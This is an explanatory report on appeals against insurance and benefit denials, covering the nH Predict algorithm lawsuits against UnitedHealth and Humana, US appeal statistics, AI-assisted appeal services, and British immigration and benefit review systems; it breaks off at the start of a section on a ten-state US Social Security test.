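The *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) in *Barrows v. Humana*, issued in August 2025 by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, held that the exhaustion rule did not apply to most of the claims. For each claim, the judge asked whether the plaintiffs could prove it without showing that Humana owed them care.

The plaintiffs could pursue a claim for breach of contract. They say Humana promised them an individual assessment and used an algorithm instead. To prove this, they need Humana's plan documents and evidence of how it handled claims, but they do not have to prove that Merkley needed another week of nursing. They want back the part of their premiums that paid for the promised assessment. They bring this claim on behalf of everyone who bought Humana's Medicare Advantage plans, including people who never claimed for anything.

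A claim under North Carolina's competition law was different because it alleged that nH Predict had led Humana to cut off care too early. To prove that, the plaintiffs would have to show that particular denials were wrong, so the exhaustion rule applied. The judge waived the rule for this claim, and for any other that might need it, on grounds similar to Tunheim's. But the judge regarded the complaint about Humana's procedure as collateral. The judge also quoted a stricter standard, which limits waiver to cases that would otherwise get "no review at all", but applied the usual three factors. Humana could raise this if the case reaches an appeals court.

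The *Barrows* route is easier for later claimants. A customer needs evidence that the insurer broke a promise about who makes the decisions, regardless of how the appeals process works or whether anyone's health suffered. But a partial refund of premiums is a poor remedy for someone with a year of nursing home bills. If she seeks damages that depend on showing that the denial was wrong, the exhaustion rule applies again. An insurer might also block many future customers from making these claims by stating in its plan documents that it uses software to make decisions.

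The *Lokken* route suits people whose main complaint is the denial itself, but they have to show serious harm and that the appeals process is futile. A patient with one denial and an ordinary, slow appeal would probably not qualify. Other judges could reject either route, since both come from trial court rulings that they do not have to follow.

### The claims that federal law displaced

The plaintiffs' next obstacle after exhaustion was preemption, where federal law displaces state law. The Medicare Act preempts state law very broadly for private Medicare plans. Before 2003, it displaced only state rules that were inconsistent with federal ones. Now it displaces state rules that regulate the same subject as a federal Medicare standard, even if they are consistent with it.

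| Claim | *Lokken* | *Barrows* |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Can proceed | Can proceed |
| Breach of the implied duty of good faith in a contract | Can proceed | Can proceed |
| Unjust enrichment | Preempted | Can proceed |
| Fraud by concealing the use of AI | Not brought | Can proceed |
| Insurance bad faith | Preempted | Plaintiffs conceded preemption |
| State insurance and competition laws | Preempted | Preempted, partly by concession |

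A claim for bad faith would have required Tunheim to decide whether the denials, or the use of nH Predict to make them, were reasonable. Medicare rules already regulate how insurers decide on cover. For the contract claim he only had to compare UnitedHealth's conduct with its own plan documents, which said that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about care. The two courts differed on unjust enrichment because the Lokken plaintiffs based it on money owed for care, while the Humana plaintiffs based it on their premiums. (One sentence in the Kentucky opinion says that this claim is preempted, but the judge's reasoning and final order let it proceed.)

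As a result, the Lokken plaintiffs can argue that the wrong decision-maker denied their care, but they can no longer sue over whether the denial was reasonable. Tunheim also dismissed an Oregon claim about late and inadequate notice, because federal rules cover the timing and content of notices. Without UnitedHealth's promise about physicians, the plaintiffs might have had no case left.

### The insurers' defence

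According to the 2025 ruling, UnitedHealth denied using nH Predict at all. Its later account is narrower. Citing sworn statements, UnitedHealth Group says naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but not deny it. It says they send doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict.

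On this account, the software estimates how long the patient will stay, how much function she will regain and what help she will need at home. Coordinators use the estimates to plan her discharge and to help decide when to review whether she still qualifies for cover, although they have the final say on the schedule.

If a court accepts this, the contract claim may well fail, because physicians would have made every denial. But the software could still affect the number of denials. If it estimates that a patient will leave on day 17, a coordinator may schedule a review for that day, and every review is an opportunity to end coverage. Someone would have to compare the estimates with the dates of the reviews and denials to find out whether this happened, since a physician's signature on each denial would not show it.

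In the two sides' *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), Humana calls the allegations "categorically false", says that physicians make every decision to deny post-acute care, and argues that the case is unsuitable for a nationwide class action. Humana had earlier told the Kentucky court that its plan document was not a contract, but the judge pointed out that the document describes itself as "part of our contract with you". Both insurers argued that the patients should have sued the federal health secretary, but both judges disagreed.

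Humana had a stronger argument that state contract law may be unnecessary because CMS can already punish a plan that misleads its members. The judge replied that, on the facts alleged, CMS would never review Humana's conduct because no patient would complete the appeals. That does not really answer Humana's argument, since CMS can take enforcement action without waiting for an appeal. But CMS might not notice the problem without a ruling in someone's case.

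### The evidence and the timetable

The patients now have access to much of what they need to test UnitedHealth's account. UnitedHealth wanted to deal first with whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians, before the wider exchange of evidence. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in September 2025. Six months later, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required the company to produce, among other things:

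- its policies on post-acute claims since January 2017, two and a half years before it started using nH Predict
- documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions
- the savings on post-acute care that it expected from buying naviHealth
- the pay, performance reviews and disciplinary records of the coordinators and physicians who made recommendations on post-acute care
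- the names of staff involved in the denials of 300 patients
- records of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict.

UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind nH Predict, because Elkins considered them irrelevant to the contract claims, which survived preemption. On those claims, UnitedHealth could have broken its promise about physicians even if every estimate was accurate.

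Elkins allowed the older records because they may show what changed when UnitedHealth adopted the software. She cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that the company's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase alone can't show that the software was responsible, because naviHealth took over the reviews at the same time. Internal documents might distinguish the software's effect from naviHealth's, but the law firm ArentFox Schiff notes in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* that the discovery material will not be publicly available.

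UnitedHealth has since added a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which stops a court from awarding damages that would in effect replace a price approved by a regulator. The defence is aimed at the patients' attempt to recover part of their premiums, in which they argue that a plan that used nH Predict in this way was worth less than they paid. Morbey and colleagues (2026), in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave*, respond that the patients' claims concern UnitedHealth's failure to decide on cover as it promised, and that the two sides still dispute whether such claims attack an approved price at all. The patients also objected that the company had raised the defence more than a year too late. Elkins let UnitedHealth add it on 1 September 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026), but has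 not decided whether it is right. If it succeeds, it could also threaten the claims in *Barrows*, which depend heavily on overpaid premiums.

Both cases were still at the evidence stage in the autumn of 2026, and neither court had approved a class action or decided how the insurers used nH Predict. In *Barrows*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) records that both sides asked in July to change the timetable for the class action decision. In *Lokken*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had given the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request a class action and said the case should be ready for trial by about 6 December 2027. In September, Elkins asked both sides to propose later deadlines. Even on the old timetable, a trial would start more than five years after UnitedHealthcare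 stopped paying for Gene Lokken's care.

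## Who appeals a refusal of health cover, and who wins

The plaintiffs in the nH Predict lawsuits supplied their own figures for how often patients appeal and win. Official figures exist for Medicare Advantage as a whole, because CMS requires insurers to report how many prior authorization requests they deny and how the appeals end. Prior authorization is an insurer's agreement, before a treatment, to pay for it. Insurers usually require it for expensive care such as hospital stays and chemotherapy.

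### Medicare Advantage in 2024

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers received nearly 53 million requests and wholly or partly denied 4.1 million of them, according to KFF. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials (about 470,000), up from 7.5% in 2019, and at least partly won 80.7% of those appeals (about 380,000). Insurers therefore wholly or partly reversed about 9% of all denials, while about 3.6 million denials were never appealed.

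If only a fifth of those unappealed denials were wrong, about 725,000 requests would have stayed wrongly denied, nearly twice the number reversed on appeal. Appeals would then have corrected about a third of the wrong denials, even if every appeal was decided correctly.

Doctors are more likely to spend an hour on an appeal that looks winnable, so applying the 80.7% to the unappealed denials, which would make 2.9 million of them wrong, probably overstates the number of errors. Some overturned denials may also have been correct when they were made, because the first request lacked documents that were supplied later.

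A direct check of denials gives a lower figure. MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, describes the check in its *Report to the Congress* (2024). Physicians working for the federal health department's inspector general read the files of denied requests and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. Some insurers had set conditions that Medicare did not, such as an X-ray before a more advanced scan, and others had asked for more documents when the file already held enough information.

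At that 13% rate, about 530,000 of the 2024 denials were wrong. Appeals could have corrected anywhere from none of these to 380,000, leaving between 150,000 and 530,000 in place. The range is wide because nobody knows how many successful appeals overturned denials that were wrong based on the original file. The 13% may be out of date, because CMS has restricted insurers' use of their own clinical criteria since 2024.

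Success rates also differ greatly by type of care. The HHS inspector general's office (OIG) examined three kinds of post-acute care at 19 insurers in June 2024. OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) gives the results for nursing facilities, and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) presents results for all three. The last column below is the appeal rate multiplied by the overturn rate.

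| Care requested | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

The overturn rate on appeal for nursing facilities is more than twice that for long-term care hospitals, but the shares of all denials that insurers reversed are fairly close. naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary in the *Lokken* case, handled half of the nursing facility requests and denied 14% of them. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. These denials were refusals to admit patients, whereas the lawsuits mainly concern cover that ended during a stay.

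### Three insurance markets in 2025

A newer federal rule makes insurers publish some of their appeal results on their own websites, starting with the results for 2025. It also covers two other markets, Medicaid and the Affordable Care Act marketplace. Medicaid is public insurance for people with low incomes, and in most states private insurers run much of it as "managed care". The marketplace sells cover to people who don't get it from an employer or the government. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collects the results from the largest insurers in each market, but leaves out the states that run their own marketplaces.

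| Market | Appeals won | An insurer with a low rate | An insurer with a high rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 67% | Kaiser Permanente, 40% | Centene, over 90% |
| Medicaid managed care | 47% | CVS, 22% | UnitedHealth, 81% |
| Affordable Care Act marketplace | 43% | Health Care Service Corporation, 16% | Centene, 54% |

Patients won 81% of Medicare Advantage appeals in 2024 and 67% in 2025, but their chances did not necessarily fall that much. The 2024 figure covers all insurers and both urgent and ordinary requests. For 2025, KFF could use only ordinary requests from six insurers with 69% of the members. CMS also told insurers to combine all levels of appeal in the 2025 figures, but seems to have added this instruction only in early 2026, so insurers may have counted differently.

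KFF also changed how it calculated the average. For 2024, it could divide successful appeals by all appeals, but for 2025 most insurers published only percentages, so KFF weighted each insurer's percentage by its number of members. Suppose patients win 40 of 100 appeals against an insurer with 9 million members, and 810 of 900 against an insurer with 1 million. They win 85% of all these appeals, but the average weighted by membership is 45%. Kaiser probably lowers the real 2025 average in the same way. Its members win less often than other insurers' members, but they appealed only 1.6% of denials in 2024, so Kaiser barely affected that year's rate.

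A percentage published without counts can also come from only a few cases. An insurer that reports 0% does not have to say whether every appeal failed or nobody appealed. Select Health's *2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics* lists 2,461 denials of non-urgent requests, 152 appeals and 147 approvals on appeal for one Medicare contract. Patients won 97% of appeals, but the insurer reversed only 6% of its denials. CMS has proposed making all insurers publish such counts.

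### Sending upheld denials to an outside reviewer

Appeals against a refused prior authorization start with the insurer, unlike the *Lokken* patients' appeals against the end of their nursing care. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds any part of its denial, it must automatically forward the file to the Independent Review Entity, a company that CMS hires to decide these cases. The reviewer has 72 hours to decide urgent requests and generally 30 days for other treatment the patient has not yet had, according to CMS's *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)*. If the insurer dismisses the appeal instead of deciding it, the file is not forwarded automatically, and the patient has 65 days to ask the reviewer in writing to look at the dismissal.

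In the other two markets, patients have to request outside review themselves. Marketplace patients have a right to it, but the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* notes that federal rules limit outside review to disputes over medical necessity. In one study, 5% of denials were based on medical necessity.

HHS OIG's *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* (2023) examined 115 Medicaid health plans in 37 states, using 2019 data. Only 14 of the states offered an outside medical review, and patients there took 5% of upheld denials to it. Every state must offer a hearing before an official, but patients used it for only 2% of upheld denials. Patients who asked for a hearing had to collect records, present their case and wait up to 90 days for an answer. But medical reviewers reversed 46% of the denials they saw, and hearing officers reversed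 38%.

Automatically forwarding upheld denials to outside medical review could help Medicaid patients even if it did not change how insurers behave. Insurers reversed 36% of appealed denials themselves. Of the remaining cases, 5% went to outside review and 46% of those succeeded, so about 37% of appeals succeeded overall (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.05 × 0.46). If every upheld denial went to review and the same share succeeded, the total would rise to 65% (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.46). This is probably too optimistic, because patients who now ask for a review are likely to have stronger cases than those who give up.

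In Medicare Advantage, by contrast, the outside reviewer changes few results directly. Insurers reversed 82% of appealed denials in 2019, and the reviewer reversed only 9% of the cases they forwarded, which raised patients' overall success rate by less than two percentage points. Any large benefit must therefore come from insurers behaving differently because they know an outsider will review the case. HHS OIG calls this a possible "sentinel effect" and suggests it may help explain why Medicaid insurers reversed a much smaller share of appealed denials, 36%.

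The comparison is suggestive, but the two programmes differ in other ways. In 2019, Medicaid patients appealed 11% of denials and Medicare Advantage patients appealed 7.5%, so the Medicaid appeals may have included more weak cases. Patients in the two programmes also need different services, and success rates can vary by service. In traditional Medicare, where the government decides on prior authorization, patients won 64% of appeals over medical equipment in 2022 but 22% of those over certain hospital outpatient services.

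Automatic forwarding also can't explain the differences within Medicare Advantage, where every insurer must follow the same rule. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports that overturn rates for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86% across insurers. UnitedHealth reversed 81% of appealed Medicaid denials in 2025 with no automatic outside review.

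Quality ratings offer another explanation. CMS's star ratings for Medicare Advantage plans count how often the outside reviewer finds a plan's denials reasonable. KFF suggests that some insurers may expect few appeals and prefer to grant them before the reviewer can rule against the plan. An insurer that granted every appeal in 2024 would still have kept 88.5% of its denials, if its patients appealed at the average rate. If this explanation is right, the threat of outside review helps patients who appeal but gives the insurer no reason to make better first decisions.

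Insurers would overturn many of their own denials whether they reviewed appeals carefully or gave in to protect their ratings, and either way the outside reviewer would get mostly weak appeals. That fits MedPAC's finding that the reviewer upheld 96% of the urgent and pre-treatment denials it decided in 2021, although a reviewer who deferred too much to insurers would produce the same result. In January, the Federation of American Hospitals (FAH, 2026) urged CMS to keep the measures on appeals in the ratings. If CMS dropped them but kept automatic forwarding, a sharp fall in reversals would suggest that insurers had been protecting their scores.

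The inspector general recommended automatic outside review for Medicaid, and CMS did not say whether it agreed. The case for automatic review is good even if the sentinel effect is small, because so few Medicaid patients request a review themselves.

### Why people do not appeal

Estimates of how often people appeal vary widely. In the Commonwealth Fund survey of 4,589 privately insured adults under 65, about half of those who had a denial in the past year said they had challenged it. In Medicare Advantage, 11.5% of denials were appealed. Patients with marketplace plans appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, according to PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*.

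These figures measure different things. Insurers count formal appeals against each denial, including denials of small bills that a patient may never have noticed or thought of as a dispute. The survey asked people about denials of care a doctor had recommended for them or a family member. People are more likely to remember serious denials, and some may count an angry phone call as a challenge. The survey is more useful than the insurers' data for finding out why people who know about a denial don't challenge it.

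Many of them thought an appeal would make no difference. Others doubted they had a right to appeal, or did not know whom to contact. State regulators told the inspector general that some Medicaid insurers' denial letters left out the reason or how to appeal, or described the right to a hearing incorrectly.

Appeals often succeed, despite the belief that they are futile. Among people who challenged a prior authorization denial, 30% said the insurer approved the care, and another quarter got approval for a different treatment. A third were still without cover. But appeals can be slow. Nearly 80% of those who had an answer had waited at least two weeks for it. Where the insurer had refused to pay for care already given, more than 60% had waited at least a month.

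The effort of appealing matters too, as the survey's focus groups show. One woman's insurer refused to pay for an ultrasound it had said it would cover. She described being passed between staff on the phone and waiting days for replies to her messages. A man trying to get genetic testing covered for his wife, who had cancer, got eight different answers from eight people. Some patients said their hospital or doctor had threatened to send the unpaid bill to a debt collector while the appeal was pending. One man in his thirties paid for his laboratory tests himself because he was busy and feared for his credit record. Interim relief for him would have meant pausing the bill, which an insurer's appeals department can't do alone.

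Illness makes appealing harder, though it doesn't always mean fewer appeals. A physician told MedPAC about a patient with a lung mass who had worked up the courage to go for a scan, learned on arrival that her insurer had denied it, and did not return for eight months. Yet patients seeking admission to long-term care hospitals, who are among the sickest, appealed 36% of denials, perhaps because the care is expensive and hospital staff can file the appeal. Appealing is much harder for a sick person who has nobody to do the paperwork.

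Medicaid patients appealed about as often in 2019 as Medicare Advantage patients do now, so low income doesn't appear to be a simple barrier to appealing either. The difference comes at the next step, where Medicare Advantage cases are forwarded automatically and most Medicaid patients stop. These rates are averages for whole programmes, and doctors file some of the appeals, so they can't show whether a poorer patient is less likely to appeal than a richer one with the same denial. Debt does put pressure on people with little money. In the survey, 43% of those whose insurer had refused to pay for past care said they were still paying off the resulting debt.

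### Appeals written with AI

Several services now use AI to do some of this work. Claimable, founded in 2024, charges $50 for an appeal letter with medical and legal arguments. Its developers restricted the software to selected medical studies, insurance law, clinical policies and earlier appeals so that it would not invent evidence. As a result, it covers only 28 conditions and 90 treatments, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*.

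Counterforce Health, a nonprofit in North Carolina, uses software to analyse the denial and the patient's policy, then writes an appeal letter for free. POZ's *AI vs AI* also describes Sheer Health, which uses AI and human staff to answer billing questions for free but charges to handle disputes for patients.

The published success rates come from the services themselves. IBTimes UK's *Claimable* reported a success rate of over 85% for the company's first few hundred appeals, and WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials* later gave 75%. In ShiftShapers' *AI Declares War on Denials with Neal Shah*, Counterforce Health put its rate at over 70%, compared with 40–50% nationally. But Medicare Advantage patients won 81% of their appeals in 2024, when Claimable had just started. People who use these services have already decided to appeal, and Claimable's customers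 also have a condition the service handles and think their case is worth paying $50 to appeal.

A fair test would offer the software to a random half of patients with new denials and compare how many in each half eventually got their care. It would have to include patients who never appealed, because the software's main benefit may be that more people appeal.

One patient's case shows how hard it is to tell what a letter achieved. *AI Helps Woman Win Appeal Over Health Insurance Denial* (iHeart, 2025) reports that a woman named Reisen used Counterforce Health to write an 11-page letter to the Pennsylvania Insurance Commission, and won cover for her medication on her third appeal. Her insurer said that AI had not influenced the decision, and that a reviewer had overlooked her ADHD diagnosis in the earlier rounds. If so, a one-line letter pointing out the diagnosis might have worked as well,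 but she still needed a third appeal to get someone to notice what was already on file.

AI tools mainly reduce the effort and expert knowledge needed to appeal. They help less with people who don't know they can appeal or who expect to lose, unless they also explain people's rights and chances of winning. Medicare Advantage figures up to 2024 show no large effect on the number of appeals. Most of the rise in appeals since 2019 came before these services existed, and the share of denials that patients appealed fell from 11.7% in 2023 to 11.5% in 2024.

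A large rise in appeals would strain the outside reviewer most. Suppose AI doubled the number of Medicare Advantage appeals from the 2024 level, and the extra appeals were weaker and succeeded only 40% of the time. Patients would win about 190,000 more reversals, but the number of cases that insurers fully upheld, and therefore had to forward, would grow from about 91,000 to 374,000. An agency that promises automatic forwarding has to pay for enough reviewers to prevent a backlog.

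Insurers can respond with AI of their own. Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, warned on PBS of an "AI arms race" in which insurers improve their software as patients get better at fighting back. If appeals are cheap to answer, insurers might reject more of them. They could also use the appeals to find the kinds of denial that are repeatedly overturned for the same reason, and stop issuing them.

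Patients' software may pressure insurers to do that. Unell (2026), in *AI Denials & AI Appeals*, gives the example of an insurer that demands an X-ray before it will pay for an MRI scan. The inspector general's physicians had found the same kind of demand behind wrongful denials in Medicare Advantage. If a regulator in California has overturned a denial based on such a demand, the software can reuse the regulator's wording in another patient's appeal. An insurer that keeps demanding X-rays first could then face the same argument from every patient who uses the software.

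## British internal reviews of immigration and benefit decisions

Britain has twice changed its mix of internal and independent review, which makes it possible to compare results before and after. In immigration, Parliament replaced many appeals to an independent tribunal with a review inside the department that had made the decision. In benefits, people can still appeal to a tribunal but must now ask the department to reconsider first. Officials made and reviewed these decisions without AI agents.

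### From tribunal to administrative review

The Immigration Act 2014 cut the types of immigration decision that people could appeal to a tribunal from 17 to four, mostly concerning asylum, human rights and European law. Someone refused a student or work visa can now usually ask only for administrative review, in which another official at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, checks the decision for casework errors such as a misapplied rule or an overlooked document. A review normally costs £80, which the Home Office refunds if the applicant succeeds. The reviewer works from the papers and can rarely consider new evidence. An applicant who loses can seek judicial review, but the judge examines whether the decision was lawful and does not normally decide the facts again.

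Success rates fell sharply under the new reviews. In 2012–13, people trying to extend their stay in Britain won 49% of their appeals. *An inspection of the Administrative Review processes* (Bolt, 2016) reported that only 8% of the new reviews succeeded when the original decision was made in Britain, compared with 21% for decisions made overseas and 22% at the border. Bolt was the Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who examines the Home Office's work independently.

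Reviewers could correct fewer kinds of mistake than judges, and the people asking for reviews may have had weaker cases, so the fall from 49% to 8% does not by itself show that reviewers did a worse job. The Home Office had estimated that its own casework errors caused about 60% of the appeals it lost. If nothing else had changed, reviewers looking only for those errors would have allowed about 29% of cases (0.49 × 0.6).

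Bolt's inspectors also read the files of 140 reviews requested by students and skilled workers in Britain. They found 18 refusals that were wrong under the Home Office's own rules and guidance. Reviewers had withdrawn 7 of these and upheld the other 11.

| Group of cases | Share |
|---|---|
| Appeals won before the Act | 49% |
| Appeals won because of casework errors (estimate) | 29% |
| Sampled reviews that should have succeeded | 13% |
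| Sampled reviews in which the reviewer withdrew a wrong refusal | 5% |

On these rough figures, the narrower grounds explain the drop from 49% to 29%, and poor reviewing explains the drop from 13% to 5%. The drop from 29% to 13% is harder to explain. First decisions may have improved, people with weaker cases may have applied, or the Home Office may have overestimated its share of the blame for lost appeals. Eighteen wrong refusals are also too few for precise shares.

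Poor reviewing therefore probably caused less of the fall than the success rates suggest, but reviewers still missed 11 of the 18 wrong refusals, which was serious for the people affected. In five of those 11 cases, the Home Office agreed to reconsider after the applicant threatened to go to court. In two, it gave way after the applicant started a case. It did not refund the £80 to these applicants.

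In *A Different Tale of Judicial Power*, the legal scholars Tomlinson and Thomas (2019) conclude that administrative review has weakened people's ability to challenge the government. They note that in 2004 an earlier form of immigration review had a success rate of 1%, compared with 40% for appeals. Their conclusion holds even if most of the later fall in success rates came from the narrower grounds for review, because the government chose those grounds and applicants lost the wider hearing. But success rates are weak evidence of the quality of reviews. By 2016–17, the success rate for reviews of decisions made in Britain had fallen further, to 3.4%, while a new inspection found that the Home Office was handling these reviews considerably better.

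The Home Office had promised to compare the results of reviews with its 60% estimate and investigate any discrepancy. Bolt found no evidence that anyone there had questioned the 8% rate.

### Separate reviewers and experienced reviewers

A new team in Manchester reviewed decisions made in Britain. It had its own managers and no contact with the original officials about individual cases. Most of its junior reviewers had no experience of the visa system they were checking, and permanent staff were in the minority. In more than half of the sampled files, the reviewers had not properly considered the points the applicant raised, and their letters often repeated the first refusal.

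Overseas reviewers had a much better record than the Manchester team. In 65 sampled files, they withdrew 14 wrong refusals and missed seven. They were more senior and examined the whole decision, whereas the Manchester reviewers kept to the points the applicant had raised. But the overseas reviewer usually worked in the same visa office as the official who had refused the application, which looks less fair, and Bolt thought it made independence hard to demonstrate.

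The samples are small and the cases differed, but the reviewers' experience and wider view of the file seem to have mattered more than their independence from the first official. An insurer could easily repeat the Manchester mistake by sending appeals against its AI agent to a separate team of temporary staff who don't understand the policy. Those staff would be independent of the agent but might still copy its reasons into their replies.

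Some applicants never got a review. Bolt's inspectors checked 40 applications that the Home Office had rejected as invalid and found that 12 had been rejected wrongly, six of them because staff had treated them as late. An organisation that measures only the success rate of completed reviews will miss this kind of error.

### Better reviews and much longer waits

According to Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of Administrative Reviews*, reviewers had become generally good at correcting objective mistakes by 2019. Reviews were still "of little or no value" when someone was refused because an official did not believe them. For example, an official might refuse a student because the official doubts that she intends to study. A tribunal could have listened to her, but a reviewer has the same papers as the first official and asks only whether that official's view was unreasonable. The Home Office's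 *Review of appeals process changes in the Immigration Act 2014* (2026) confirms that the department does not intend to change this.

In the latest inspection, in 2025, inspectors doubted the reasoning in only one of 114 review decisions by the main unit. A separate team that handles reviews at the border usually replied within 28 days, but the inspectors criticised the reasoning in seven of the 11 cases they read.

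The main unit's problem is now delay. Ministers had promised a 28-day standard, which the Home Office largely met until 2019 but abandoned in 2021. Reviews completed in June 2025 took an average of 185 days for decisions made in Britain and 207 for those made overseas. The kind of immigration appeal these reviews replaced took about 16 weeks in 2013. A student who wins after 207 days may have missed the start of her course, in which case correcting the mistake doesn't give her what she applied for.

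Reviews took longest in a scheme for European citizens and their families already living in Britain, averaging 836 days. The Home Office accepted new evidence in these cases, and it blames delays elsewhere partly on this extra work and partly on a surge in applications after the pandemic. Letting people correct the file therefore takes more staff time, although the European cases alone can't show how much.

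Applicants already in Britain generally keep their existing permission to stay while they wait for a review. This interim relief protects people with good cases, but it also rewards hopeless applications, more so as the queue gets longer. Tuckett describes a unit that took cases mostly in the order they arrived, so even invalid applications could sit in the queue for months. Checking validity and urgency on arrival would help applicants with good and bad cases more than making everyone wait equally.

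### Asking twice for a benefit

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) decides about 12 million benefit claims a year. Before 2013, a claimant who disagreed with a decision could appeal straight to a tribunal. The DWP then routinely reviewed the decision internally. If it changed the decision in the claimant's favour, the appeal ended. Otherwise, the case went on to the tribunal automatically.

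In 2013, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) introduced mandatory reconsideration. Claimants now have to ask the DWP to reconsider a decision and, if they are still unhappy, lodge a separate appeal with a tribunal. The same two bodies already examined disputes before 2013, so the main change is that claimants have to act twice.

New appeals fell by 73% between 2013–14 and 2014–15. The DWP took this as evidence that it was settling disputes earlier. But there were also fewer decisions to appeal, because decision-making had slowed after the company carrying out many of the health assessments left its contract early. The DWP's explanation also fits poorly with later outcomes. Tomlinson and Thomas report that 20% of the 1.4 million reconsiderations decided from 2013 to 2018 succeeded, while the success rate at tribunals rose from 40% to 65%.

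Tribunals changed a larger share of decisions than before, which shows that the DWP was still refusing many people with good cases after reconsideration. If reconsideration had caught most of the clear mistakes, tribunals should have received weaker cases. The rise does not show that reconsideration was getting worse, because people with weak cases may have given up after the first refusal.

The DWP argues that tribunals often see evidence that its officials did not have. This is partly true, because a tribunal can question the claimant in person and usually has a member with medical or other specialist knowledge. But it doesn't explain the cases in which claimants scored no points in their disability assessment, sent more information for the reconsideration, got no points again and then received the maximum from the tribunal. Both claimants and tribunal judges complained that reconsideration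 was often a formality.

### How many disability claimants stop

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps with the extra costs of long-term illness or disability, and about four million people in England and Wales receive it. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) reports that 28% of reconsiderations changed the award in the five years to April 2026. The table covers decisions made after an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025.

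| | First decision on a claim | Review of an existing award |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsiderations followed by an appeal | 34% | 37% |
| Appeals the DWP conceded before a hearing | 19% | 45% |
| All original decisions overturned at a hearing | 3% | 1% |

The bottom row is less reassuring than it looks because it includes decisions that claimants were happy with and others they never challenged. Tribunals change a much larger share of the cases they hear. Benefits and Work's *Almost 100,000 wait for appeal as success rates fall* reports that claimants won 64% of PIP appeals in one quarter.

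If the general 28% rate applies, 280 of every 1,000 people who ask the DWP to reconsider a first decision get a different award. About 340 lodge an appeal and the other 660 stop. At least 380 people therefore stop without having gained anything, even if all 280 with a changed award are among those who stop.

The DWP concedes about 65 of the 340 appeals before a hearing. If the other 275 all go to a hearing and win at the 64% rate, 176 succeed. The 380 people who did not appeal probably have weaker cases on average, but even if their chances were only a third as good, about 80 of them would have received a better award by appealing.

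Evidence about why they stop is less precise than these counts. Tomlinson and Thomas, drawing on earlier research by Simon Halliday and Dave Cowan, suggest that fatigue is likely to be a major factor. People with long-term disabilities or mental illness may lack the energy or confidence to continue after a second refusal. Cuts to legal aid and advice services have left fewer advisers to tell them that their chances improve at the tribunal. Many advisers expected reconsideration to fail. Robert Martin, a former president of the tribunal chamber that hears benefit appeals, told MPs in 2014 that he was concerned about people with "winnable cases" dropping out.

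Some of those who stop have presumably accepted a good explanation or realised that they don't qualify. Only a recheck of unappealed decisions could show how many others gave up on a good case.

The DWP also argued that someone who asked for reconsideration too late, and did not get an extension, had no right to appeal to the tribunal. The Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from the first tribunal, rejected this in 2017. It held that vulnerable people with good claims could easily miss the deadline, and that the rule would have let the DWP control who could appeal. The US Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Woodford v. Ngo*, holding that a prisoner who had missed the deadline for an internal grievance could not then sue.

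### Paying people while they wait

Someone whose benefit has stopped may also give up because she can't afford to continue. *R (Connor) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2020) concerned Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose health limits their ability to work. A claimant whom the DWP found fit for work could often receive the benefit while a tribunal appeal was pending. But she could appeal only after the DWP had reconsidered its decision, and it had no deadline for doing so. The DWP paid her none of this benefit while she waited.

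The High Court held that requiring mandatory reconsideration before an appeal disproportionately restricted access to the tribunal for claimants who would have received payment during an appeal. The requirement delayed both their independent hearing and the money they needed while waiting for it. The ruling left mandatory reconsideration in place for other claimants.

That makes *Connor* a rather narrow protection. PIP claimants who lose their benefit don't receive it during a reconsideration or an appeal, so they can't argue that the first stage delays interim payments. An organisation that offers no interim relief is therefore less open to this challenge than one that offers it only at the second stage.

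In Scotland, where Adult Disability Payment has replaced Personal Independence Payment (PIP), people who challenge a decision to reduce or stop an existing award can receive Short-term Assistance to keep their income at the earlier level. How much this helps depends on how many people claim it. The Scottish Commission on Social Security's *Literature Review Decision making for Adult Disability Payment* (2026) covers take-up, among other subjects.

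### Ten American states without reconsideration

People refused disability benefits by the US Social Security Administration (SSA) normally have to ask for reconsideration by a different official before they can go to an administrative law judge. In October 1999, the SSA began a test in ten states that let people skip this stage. It compared the results with those of offices that kept the usual process.

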